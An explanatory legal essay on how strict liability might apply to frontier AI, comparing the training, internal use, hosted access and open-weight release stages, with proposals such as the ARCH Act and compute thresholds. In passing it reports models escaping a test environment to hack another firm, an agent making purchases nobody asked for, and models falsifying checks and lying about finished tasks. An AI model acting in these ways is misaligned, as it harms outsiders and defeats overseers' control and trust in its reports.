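# Which Conduct Should Strict Liability for Frontier AI Cover: Training, Internal Use, Public Deployment or Weight Release?

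## Strict liability for dangerous activities and the stages of an AI model's life

Strict liability is liability for causing harm, without proof that the defendant was careless. It is part of tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury and recover money. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, and judges have made most of it case by case. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of dangerous activities, and blasting is the standard example. Some legal scholars and campaigners now want to add frontier AI to that list. Frontier AI here means the work of the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose models.

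Anyone who proposes strict liability for frontier AI must say which conduct counts as the dangerous activity. A developer trains a model, uses it inside the company, sells access to it and sometimes publishes its weights for anyone to download. Other people then modify the model or use it. Because different people act at different stages, the choice of activity also determines who pays when a model causes a disaster.

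### Strict liability, negligence and product liability

Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) illustrates strict liability with dynamite. If rubble from a blast hits a passer-by, the blaster must pay, however carefully they worked. So must the owner of a pet tiger that bites a neighbour. The victim must still prove that the defendant caused the harm. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting*, reprinted by Open Casebook, Maine's highest court adopted strict liability for dangerous activities in a suit over property damage from blasting. It sent the case back because the two sides still disputed whether the blasting had caused the damage.

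Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In Weil's example, a driver runs someone over in an SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to everyone else on the road.

Courts are badly placed to judge whether a person should have taken up an activity at all, or in that place, or on that scale, as Simons explains in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (2009). This is one of the main arguments for strict liability, because a person who knows that he will pay for all the harm has a reason to make that judgment himself. Simons also sets out an argument from fairness, which is that the blaster, for his own benefit, exposes the neighbours to a danger that they do not impose on him.

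Product liability makes sellers and distributors pay for harm caused by defective products. For example, a shopper who cuts her mouth on a splinter of glass in a tin of soup can recover from the manufacturer without showing how the glass got in or who should have noticed it. Lawyers often call product liability "strict", but Simons finds it truly strict in only two main settings, manufacturing flaws and impurities in food. Elsewhere, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), it mixes strict rules with rules much closer to negligence, and the mixture varies by state.

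### The tests in the two Restatements

Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case that the House of Lords decided in 1868. Mill owners had built a reservoir, and the water broke through old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's mine. The owners had not known about the workings and had not themselves been careless, but they had to pay. American courts adopted the principle slowly and unevenly. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, then wrote a version of it into its Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law that courts often follow but can reject.

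The Second Restatement, which the institute published in 1977, has the rule in two sections. Under section 519, whoever carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for the resulting harm to people, land or belongings, even after taking the utmost care. The liability extends only to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous in the first place. Section 520 contains six factors for deciding whether an activity qualifies. Boston reproduces the full text in *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (1999); in shortened form the factors are:

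- (a) a high degree of risk of some harm;
- (b) the likelihood that the harm will be great;
- (c) the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care;
- (d) the extent to which the activity is not in common usage;
- (e) how inappropriate the activity is to the place;
- (f) the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A court weighs these together, and the results depend heavily on circumstances, as two Maryland cases show. In 1969 the state's highest court upheld strict liability for a petrol station that had put a large storage tank beside a family's water well. Nearly forty years later, a homeowner sought to hold builders strictly liable after they drove piles into Baltimore's Inner Harbor, 325 feet from her house, to support 58 new homes. A jury awarded her about $55,000 for cracked walls, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. Judge Rubin, writing for an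 appeals court in *Gallagher v. H.V. Pierhomes, LLC* (2008), upheld that decision and noted that the suitability of the activity to its place had often been the most important factor in Maryland's cases.

Boston found a different pattern nationally. He read roughly 100 decisions from 35 years and concluded that factor (c) nearly always decides the outcome. Courts tend to assume that reasonable care can reduce almost any risk to an acceptable level, so they require the victim to prove negligence. Plaintiffs rarely win, and Simons adds that in some states blasting is the only activity that qualifies for strict liability.

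The Third Restatement replaced the six factors with two conditions. Its section 20, which appears in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, a class handout, again makes a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity strictly liable for physical harm. An activity is abnormally dangerous if both of the following are true:

1. it poses a risk of physical harm that is foreseeable and that remains highly significant "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors";
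2. it is not one of common usage.

Two of the changes are important for AI. The drafters dropped the activity's value to the community as a factor, so a defendant can no longer escape strict liability simply by showing that the activity is useful. They also turned common usage from one of six factors into a complete bar to strict liability, and they read the term broadly. Even if a single company runs all the gas mains in a town, the activity counts as common because the pipes reach most people's homes. Shavell, in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), argues against requiring that an activity be uncommon, since this exempts hunting, construction and gas transmission however dangerous they are. He thinks the requirement was invented in the first Restatement. That is a serious argument for reforming the rule, but a court that follows section 20 as written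 has to apply the bar.

The Third Restatement also denies strict liability to people who come into contact with the activity to benefit from it. A zoo is strictly liable if an animal escapes and mauls someone who lives nearby, but a visitor who came to see the animals has to prove negligence. Many states have kept the Second Restatement, so both tests remain in use.

### "Carries on" and "all actors"

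Much of the argument about AI depends on two phrases in these tests. Both Restatements attach liability to the person who "carries on" the activity. With blasting, that person is seldom in doubt. A case from Spokane shows how hard it becomes to identify that person once a dangerous thing has passed through several hands.

Tom Reinland, an auctioneer, paid $32,500 for the contents of a junkyard, including a sealed tank of chlorine that he said he never saw. He hired a recycler to clear the scrap for a share of the proceeds. The recycler loaded the tank onto a scrap company's truck, and the driver took it away without inspecting it, although company policy forbade him to accept sealed tanks. At the company's yard, a crane operator placed the tank in a cutting machine and a third employee switched the machine on. The gas killed the crane operator and injured another worker, Felix Schuck, who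 sued. The trial judge dismissed his strict liability claim against Reinland, but the Washington Court of Appeals reversed in *Schuck v. Beck* (2021) and held Reinland strictly liable. The court conceded that the question was difficult and that the state's supreme court might disagree.

Other courts have been much less willing to trace liability back along such a chain. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that a manufacturer of dangerous objects is usually not strictly liable once the objects have left its possession. The Third Restatement takes the same view of guns, attributing the danger to their improper use rather than their sale. A developer that has sold access to a model, or given the model away, would likely argue that someone else was carrying on the activity when the harm occurred.

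The other phrase concerns the risk that remains when all actors take reasonable care. In one hypothetical from the Lewis & Clark handout, a farmer burns the straw off his 50 acres. Even when farmers take every reasonable precaution, about 10 percent of such fires escape, and those that do cause substantial damage.

The farmer is almost the only person whose care affects the risk. The words "all actors" also cover the victim and anyone else involved, but this hardly matters for traditional dangerous activities. Simons quotes the drafters' remark that no activity on the list has an accident rate that depends much on potential victims' care. Harm from an AI model, by contrast, may involve the actions of a customer, a company that altered the model, or a criminal. If a court assumes that all these people take reasonable care, it may exclude much of the risk from its calculation. How much it excludes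 depends on how it has defined the activity.

### From pre-training to use as an agent

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes how developers make and release models. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. It consists of a vast quantity of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

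**Pre-training.** The developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and chooses the model's general structure. The weights start out more or less random. A learning algorithm gives the model a fragment such as "The cat sat on a", compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights so that the next guess is slightly better. It repeats this until the guesses are reliable. At this point the model can do little besides continue a text. The total number of arithmetic operations is the model's training compute, which lawmakers often use to define a frontier model. Developers commonly rent the computers from cloud companies such as Amazon or Microsoft, so the weights may be stored on another company's machines while the developer controls them.

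**Fine-tuning.** The developer trains the model further to change how it behaves. Human annotators write good answers for it to imitate, or judge answers so that the developer can build a separate scoring model that rewards better responses. In another method, the model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the lines of reasoning that succeeded. Ramakrishnan credits this method with most of the recent gains in programming and mathematics. The developer also uses fine-tuning to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer still holds the weights at this stage. Even after training ends, extra computing time for each answer or additional software around the model can make it markedly more capable.

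During **internal deployment**, the developer's own staff use the model, mostly for AI research but also to test and monitor other models. No customer is involved and the weights stay with the developer, but the model can still harm outsiders. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's online database. Ramakrishnan calls this the first known case of an internally deployed model getting out of a frontier company and causing trouble elsewhere.

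**Hosted access.** Customers use the model through an app such as ChatGPT, or connect their own software to it through a programming interface (API). They send inputs and receive outputs, but the weights stay on computers the provider controls. The developer can therefore watch for suspicious requests, ask users to prove who they are, fix faults and cut people off. These safeguards are imperfect, and determined users get round them. The developer can also restrict access to selected users. In 2026, for example, Anthropic initially offered a model with strong hacking abilities only to certain organisations, including some responsible for critical infrastructure.

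**Open-weight release.** The developer posts the weights online, where anyone can download a complete copy. Outside researchers can then study the model's inner workings, which they generally cannot do through an API. But the developer can no longer monitor the model, correct it or take it back, and anyone with modest technical skill can remove its trained refusals by fine-tuning.

**Modification by others.** A modifier fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that receives a copy of a developer's weights and fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. Strictly speaking, the university creates a new model, whose weights it holds, and leaves the original unchanged. A customer who fine-tunes through an API also gets a modified version, but the provider keeps the weights and can withdraw access.

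**Use as an agent.** A deployer, either a business or a private individual, gives the model a goal and the tools to pursue it, such as a web browser or control of a computer. The model then takes a series of steps without approval for each one. An early OpenAI agent spent $31 of a user's money on eggs he had not told it to buy. The weights may be on the original developer's machines, another host's or the deployer's own, depending on how the deployer obtained the model.

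In practice, these stages repeat and overlap. Companies keep fine-tuning models that are already on sale, and they use the same model internally and commercially at the same time. An employee, an outside hacker or a hostile state may also steal a copy of the weights at any point. The thief then has the same access to the weights as someone who downloads an open-weight model, although the developer never chose to release them.

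### The law that applies to AI developers now

Negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the right foundation for this area, and Weil, who wants to go well beyond it, agree on this. Weil objects that negligence covers too little. If a developer runs all the standard tests before release and a user then defeats the safeguards to commit a huge fraud, the developer will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail.

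Product liability may apply in some states, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. Applying the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to AI is still a proposal. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier development "could conceivably" qualify, since few firms do it and the risks may prove unusually large, but they warn that courts are slow to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities. A legislature could add them by statute.

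### Five cases

Five hypothetical cases help compare the proposals. In each, a developer, D, has trained a frontier model, M, and 120 people die. The facts do not establish whether anyone was careless.

1. **The internal test.** While D's staff are testing M inside the company, M reaches outside systems and disables a hospital network. The failure kills 120 people.
2. **The API customer.** D offers M through an API. A customer uses it to attack a water utility, and the attack kills 120 people.
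3. **The modified model.** D publishes M's weights. F downloads them and fine-tunes away the safeguards. A criminal uses F's version in an attack that kills 120 people.
4. **The stolen weights.** A thief takes M's weights from D and uses the model in an attack that kills 120 people.
5. **The logistics agent.** O, a logistics firm, runs M as an agent in its business. The agent's actions injure people, and 120 of them die.

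## Development, training and release as one activity

The widest proposals treat a developer's whole course of work, from the first training run to the model's release, as one dangerous activity. The argument for this is that the danger comes from a combination of decisions, all made by one company. In the example of the API customer who attacks a water utility, suppose that D had trained M to be very good at finding software flaws, given it refusals that a patient user could get round, and sold access without checking who was buying. None of these decisions would have killed anyone by itself. Strong hacking skills matter much less in a model that no outsider can reach, and lax identity checks hardly matter for a model that can only correct spelling.

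The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, applies the same reasoning in its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (the ARCH Act), a model bill for state legislatures published in July 2026. The bill's findings attribute every catastrophe that an AI model causes to the people who designed, trained and released it. That is an overstatement, because a catastrophe can also result from a criminal's decision to misuse a model, but the developer is usually the only party involved at every step before release.

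A rule that covers only one stage also gives the developer a reason to move the risk to another. If strict liability began at public release, D could keep its most capable model inside the company, profit from the research it did there, and face only a negligence claim if the model disabled a hospital network. Such a rule would not have covered the OpenAI model that escaped from its testing environment in July 2026. If the rule covered only training, D could train a less capable model and improve it afterwards with extra computing time and better software. If it covered only hosted access, D could publish the weights instead.

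Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence, accepts that liability rules influence such choices, and worries that strict liability would distort developers' decisions about whether and how to make a model's abilities available. He also lists the ways a model can do harm, including through internal use, theft, open release, customised versions and careless entrustment of a dangerous model to someone else. He thinks this variety favours negligence, which already covers all of them. The same list also gives supporters of strict liability a reason to define the activity broadly.

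The Future of Life Institute makes a related complaint, that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the model, but it gives no examples. Defining the activity widely would not solve this problem, because a contract can shift the cost of an accident to another company however the activity is defined. The ARCH Act therefore separately voids any contract clause that makes another firm cover a frontier developer's liability under the Act.

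### Four wordings

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil proposes that courts recognise "training and deploying" advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. The *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish the paper in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Weil has described these systems as having unpredictable and uncontrollable properties. He considers it clear that training and deploying frontier models are not in common usage, because they require so much computing power. That reason fits training better than deployment, since a small firm can deploy a frontier model through an API without owning the computers.

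Weil expects more argument over whether a highly significant risk remains when everyone takes reasonable care. He thinks it does, but concedes that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation". In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he would prefer legislatures to make the change, because liability can influence developers only if they know about it in advance.

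Weil's word "deploying" could refer to a developer putting a model into service or to a hospital using it on its wards. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and they suffer severe side effects. He wants the damages to influence both "developers and deployers", so the company running the trial may also be carrying on the dangerous activity.

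Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, starts from particular uses of AI. She examines a widely used tool that analyses patient data to decide who should receive extra care, and that favoured White patients over Black patients. She applies the six factors of the Second Restatement and concludes that using the tool may qualify as abnormally dangerous. She limits her claim to uses of AI that are themselves abnormally dangerous and that injure people, land or belongings. She would also drop two of the six factors, common usage and appropriateness to the place, because she thinks they fit AI badly.

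Henson's definition is about use, but her main reason for strict liability is that the creators of AI admit they do not know what it can do. If a hospital uses a tool that its maker does not understand, the definition suggests that the hospital should be liable, while the reason suggests that the maker should be.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, written in response to the OpenAI escape, Porcaro (2026) suggests strict liability for harm from "testing or using" a model. The company that hosts the model and the person who uses it would each be liable for the whole loss. "Testing or using" covers the stage at which the escape happened, but not training or the publication of weights.

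| Proposal | Conduct covered | Who would pay | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil | Training and deploying | Developers, and perhaps deployers | Whether "deploying" includes a developer's internal use; how unpredictable a system must be |
| Henson | Certain uses of AI | AI companies | Whether the maker or the user carries on the activity; which uses of a general-purpose model qualify |
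| Porcaro | Testing and using | The host and the user | Whether a developer that publishes its weights and hosts nothing owes anything |
| Future of Life Institute | Development, training and release | Frontier developers only | Whether an unreleased model counts; whether API access is "release" |

### What the ARCH Act covers

The ARCH Act creates strict liability only for catastrophic harm. Section 3(2) lists four kinds:

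- the death of 100 or more people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economic stability, public health or safety;
- property damage of more than $1 billion over any twelve months.

The Act counts deaths and injuries from a single event or over twelve months across all of one developer's models, so a hundred unconnected deaths in a year would meet the first threshold. Ramakrishnan cites several lawsuits over suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. If families could trace a hundred such deaths in one year to one company's frontier models, the Act would cover those deaths, although the institute's own examples are bioweapons and crippled infrastructure.

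The infrastructure category has no numerical threshold. It also goes beyond the common law, which limits this kind of strict liability to physical harm. An attack that shut down a state's payment systems for a week might qualify even if it injured nobody and damaged no property.

In section 5(a), the legislature declares the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model by a frontier developer to be an abnormally dangerous activity under the state's common law. A judge would then not need to apply the six factors of the Second Restatement or the two conditions of the Third. But if M disabled the hospital network before D released it, D's lawyers would point to the word "and" and argue that developing and training M was only part of the activity.

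Section 5(b) makes that argument largely irrelevant. It makes a frontier developer strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model", with no reference to training, release or any other stage. A later clause limits liability to developers who contributed to the model that caused the harm. Without that clause, a literal reading would make a developer liable for harm caused by a rival's model. All five hypothetical cases involve 120 deaths, so they pass the first threshold. If M caused those deaths and D passes the Act's training-compute test, section 5(b) covers D whether M was being tested, on sale or stolen. A separate clause may narrow D's liability if D published the weights.

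The definition of a frontier model would rarely help D after a disaster. It covers models that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and can cause catastrophic harm. A general-purpose model that has just caused 120 deaths plainly meets both conditions.

D's best remaining defence would be causation. Section 4 prevents a developer from arguing that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, but D could still argue that the attacker, not M, caused the deaths at the water utility. A court would then have to decide how much M had contributed.

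The declaration in section 5(a) may matter more for smaller accidents. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary of the bill, describes frontier development as ultra-hazardous "only when" a model causes catastrophic harm. That condition is odd, since blasting is abnormally dangerous even when nobody gets hurt. Section 5(a) contains no such condition, and the Act leaves all other claims intact. The family of one person killed by a frontier model could therefore bring an ordinary common law claim and argue that the legislature had already declared the activity abnormally dangerous. A court might decide that the declaration supports only the claims the Act creates. If it sided with the family, they would still have to show that the death resulted from development, training or release, so the exact wording of section 5(a) would matter.

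The institute's bill also never defines "high-capability AI model", a term it uses in the clause on published weights, in the list of exempt parties and at the end of the definition of a frontier model. That definition excludes models built and used for one narrow task from the "high-capability" category, when it presumably should exclude them from the frontier category. The summary supports that reading, and a court would probably treat the two terms as the same. A legislature that adopted the bill would do better to use only one of them.

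### Whether this is an activity or a business

"Development, training, and release" describes nearly everything OpenAI does, including cleaning data and running thousands of experiments that endanger nobody. A critic could fairly object that strict liability attaches to dangerous acts and not to whole businesses. A quarry owner is strictly liable for blasting, which is done at a particular place and time, but someone hit by one of the quarry's lorries has to prove negligence.

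Grouping several steps into one activity can be reasonable. Courts treat blasting as a single activity, although it involves drilling holes, packing them with explosive and setting off the charge. A frontier developer's work before release is similarly unified because one company controls all of it. It becomes less unified once customers, modifiers and criminals begin making their own decisions.

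The objection matters in practice because the common law limits liability to the activity's characteristic danger. That danger is easy to identify for blasting, but a frontier model can write software, give medical advice and negotiate contracts, and it can go wrong differently in each role. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that different uses and harms call for different rules, with negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation each governing some of them.

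Ramakrishnan adds that models bring large benefits to people who pay the developer nothing, so a developer that bears all the losses but collects only some of the gains may hold back useful abilities. Weil replies that even when an activity "broadly construed" benefits outsiders, those who carry it on are not entitled to leave others with the losses. He would reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes.

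That is a reasonable answer to the worry about lost benefits, but it does not settle where liability should stop. A judge who adopted Weil's wording would still have to decide whether it covered one family's poisoning by a chatbot's bad recipe, or only the large-scale misuse and loss of control that make Weil think the activity dangerous.

The ARCH Act largely avoids this difficulty because its harm thresholds limit its scope. Section 5(b) is in substance a rule about a class of companies and a class of disasters, and the activity in section 5(a) mainly connects that rule to the common law. Legislatures have regulated whole industries this way before. Henson points to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear plant operators. After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operators give up their defences, and victims need only prove that the accident caused their losses.

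Running a nuclear plant also involves many activities, most of them harmless. But besides imposing liability, Congress required operators to hold licences and buy insurance, made them share the cost of a large accident, and capped what they would owe. The ARCH Act contains none of these measures. Weil would not want the cap anyway, because he thinks AI developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes, directly or through insurers.

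The objection is therefore more serious for a court than for a legislature. A legislature can make certain companies pay for certain disasters, whatever it calls the activity. A court has to justify the result from existing law. The institute's appeal to a "settled rule" does not help much, because the rule is settled for activities such as blasting and not for the work of an entire industry.

### Bills in 2026

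It is unclear whether any state legislator had introduced a bill based on the ARCH Act by early December 2026. The nearest proposal in Congress is the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts announced in October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

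Other drafts in Congress could prevent states from adopting the ARCH Act. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. In June, a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state law that declares the development and training of frontier models abnormally dangerous would be an obvious target for such a ban. A law that covers only releasing or using a model would have a better chance of surviving, so a state that chose the widest definition could be left with no strict liability rule.

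## Training above a compute threshold as the activity

A state that found "development, training, and release" too broad could apply strict liability only to training runs above a compute threshold. D would then be strictly liable for M because it trained M. If courts accepted training as a cause of the deaths, D would pay in all five hypothetical cases, even the one in which a thief takes the weights. F, which only fine-tuned a copy, and O, which only ran one, would face ordinary claims.

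The main reason for choosing training is that training gives a model its abilities. M can attack a water utility because D's training made it good at finding software flaws. Customers, modifiers and thieves decide how to use a skill that D created.

Training at this scale is also rare. Ramakrishnan writes that the handful of frontier companies and their cloud partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems.

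A company must plan such a run and reserve the computers for it, so it knows in advance roughly how much computing it will use. The EU relies on this in its AI Act, which regulates the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate a model's compute before the main training run starts. A developer that expects to pass the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. A state could require D to buy insurance at the same point, before M has any customers or has harmed anyone.

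### How to estimate training compute

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computers perform about two operations per weight to produce the model's guess, and about four more to work out the correction. That gives the approximation in the European Commission's guidelines, in which "parameters" is another name for weights:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

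The formula is meant for large "dense" models, which use all their weights on every token. Suppose M is a dense model with 10¹² (a trillion) parameters, and D trained it on 2 × 10¹³ (20 trillion) tokens. Training M took 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. A smaller company trains another model, N, with 3 × 10¹¹ parameters on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. M is above both thresholds that lawmakers commonly use, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, while N falls between them.

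Parameter count alone would be a poor guide to training compute. In the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² operations to train. Another with 600 million took 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

An investigator who lacks these figures can instead estimate the compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes the chips achieved half of that. At that rate, 30,000 H100s would need about 94 days to train M.

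Both methods are rough, and the Commission accepts an error of 30 percent. D could therefore report 1.2 × 10²⁶ for a run that used 0.84 × 10²⁶. This error hardly matters to a regulator collecting safety documents, but in a lawsuit over 120 deaths, D would hire experts to argue that M's training compute fell below 10²⁶, and the case might depend on whether the jury believed them.

### The thresholds in four laws

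California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is a transparency law for frontier developers. In 2026, New York adopted almost the same definitions when it amended the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares both laws with the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act and the EU AI Act.

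| Law | Compute threshold | Does later fine-tuning count? | Whose training counts | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (model bill) | More than 10²⁶, in brackets for each state to confirm or change | Unclear | Anyone who "conducted or directed" the run | Strict liability for catastrophic harm |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Yes | Anyone who trained the model or began to, and used or intends to use that much computing | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
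| RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Yes | Same as SB 53 | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption that the developer can rebut | Yes | Whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

The ARCH Act applies its compute test to the developer and a separate capability test to the model. D becomes a frontier developer once it has carried out one run above 10²⁶, and it can then be liable for a smaller model capable of catastrophic harm. The company that trained N is outside the Act, however dangerous N turns out to be, unless it has also carried out a run above that threshold.

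The ARCH Act doesn't mention fine-tuning, and that could affect whether a developer crosses the threshold. Suppose D used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that rewards successful attempts. SB 53 counts both, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. The ARCH Act refers to "a training run using aggregate computational resources" above the threshold, and D would argue that it carried out two runs, both below it. A legislature could close this gap by copying SB 53's wording.

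California's wording also works better when a run goes wrong before it finishes. If M escaped when D had completed only half the planned operations, D would already be a frontier developer under SB 53, because it had begun the training and intended to pass the threshold. Under the ARCH Act, D could argue that it had not yet carried out a run of that size.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its thresholds by the cost of computing. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it covered developers that spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended Act reserves its heaviest duties and its penalties for frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million, as SB 53 does.

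Only the ARCH Act creates strict liability. In California and New York, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the RAISE Act expressly denies victims a right to sue for violations. The EU's power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), but the fines do not compensate anyone. The Commission's guidelines exclude liability law from their scope, and the EU abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). A state could borrow a compute definition from any of these laws, but it would have to create the liability itself.

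### Whether training causes the harm

M cannot hurt anyone if nobody runs it, even if D stores its weights for years. A critic could therefore say that training comes before the harm but doesn't cause it, much as making dynamite comes before blasting, and the dynamite's maker is not usually strictly liable for the blast.

The attack on the water utility would not have happened without M's training or without the chips, yet nobody thinks the chip designer was carrying on the dangerous activity. Supporters of a training rule can answer that escape, theft and misuse are the characteristic dangers that set training a frontier model apart from training a spelling checker.

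Kierans and colleagues share this view of the risk. They argue that a tool for screening job applicants is risky because of its use, while the general-purpose model underneath may be risky during training, as it acquires abilities that could help it deceive people or get round safety measures. They want better safety documentation and wider duties of care but do not propose strict liability for training. In their two main examples, a system escapes control or is stolen, so something besides the training has to go wrong.

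A model could cause harm during training. If a developer connects the reinforcement learning environment to real computer systems, for example, the model could damage them. Ramakrishnan quotes a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said it was not then using "real-world-facing tasks" of a kind that might encourage a model to seek power. The risk of harm during training depends on how the developer sets up the run, which a count of operations does not measure.

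Training can also make a model behave badly. The research organisation METR surveyed frontier companies for a May 2026 report, which Ramakrishnan also quotes. The companies described models that got round constraints, falsified checks and lied to users about having finished a task. METR inferred that training incentives caused this behaviour. If M disabled the hospital network because its training had rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means, it would be natural to say that the training caused the deaths. The same might be true of the logistics agent.

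The connection is weaker when a criminal directs the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns how to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He finds it implausible that the developer should have to pay for the theft simply because it released the model. A rule limited to catastrophic harm would exclude the theft, but the objection would still apply, because the same lessons might enable a fatal attack on a water utility.

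A legislature can avoid much of this difficulty by using training only to identify the defendant, roughly as the ARCH Act does. Victims would then have to prove that the model contributed to the disaster, but not that the training run did. A court that treated training alone as the activity would have to explain how a training run that ended months earlier caused the deaths of people who drank the town's water.

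### How well compute measures danger

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. One of its examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the Commission's usual threshold for a general-purpose model. The model does not count as general-purpose because it can only turn speech into text.

Dangerous models below the threshold are a more serious problem for a liability rule. A developer can produce one through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Suppose N's developer trains it partly on 100 billion tokens of M's answers. Generating those answers takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²³ in total, less than 1 percent of N's compute. The EU guidelines count those operations unless the answers are publicly available, but they do not count the 1.2 × 10²⁶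 operations D used to train M. N could gain much of M's hacking skill and stay far below 10²⁶ operations.

The ARCH Act extends liability to frontier developers when others have distilled their earlier models, so D might have to pay for a disaster that N caused. Oddly, N's own developer would owe nothing under the Act because it never passed 10²⁶ operations.

Better methods have a similar effect. Ramakrishnan notes that developers keep improving the transformer, the design behind most frontier models, and so need less computing to reach a given level of performance. If N's developer found methods 4.4 times as efficient as D's, N could match M with less computing. The EU guidelines do not count computing used in the exploratory research that produces such methods. A training threshold also excludes extra computation at the time of use.

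Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026, which Ramakrishnan cites, reported that AI systems went from 60 percent of the human baseline to nearly 100 percent on one important programming test in a single year. That figure does not separate the effect of more computing from that of better methods, so it does not prove that 10²⁶ is the wrong threshold. But it suggests that a threshold chosen in one year may cover a very different class of models the next.

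The EU's compute threshold dates from 2023 and is already outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). California's legislature was concerned instead that a threshold could miss dangerous models. Its findings in SB 53 acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

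A threshold that is too low burdens harmless companies less under strict liability than under regulation. Regulation makes them write safety plans and file reports, while strict liability for catastrophes makes them pay damages only if they cause one, though they may also pay for insurance. If the threshold is too high, the victims of a dangerous model that falls below it have to prove negligence or find another claim. This is a good reason to set a lower threshold for liability than for regulation, perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP, although a court may find it harder to call an activity uncommon when dozens of companies do it.

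### Capability tests and adjustable thresholds

Lawmakers can add a capability test to a compute threshold. The ARCH Act requires both a large training run by the developer and a dangerous model, so its capability test can only narrow the Act's scope. The EU's test can also widen the scope of its rules, because the European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using evidence such as benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model lacks such capabilities, but not that its safeguards make it safe. That restriction would suit strict liability, which also disregards how careful the defendant was.

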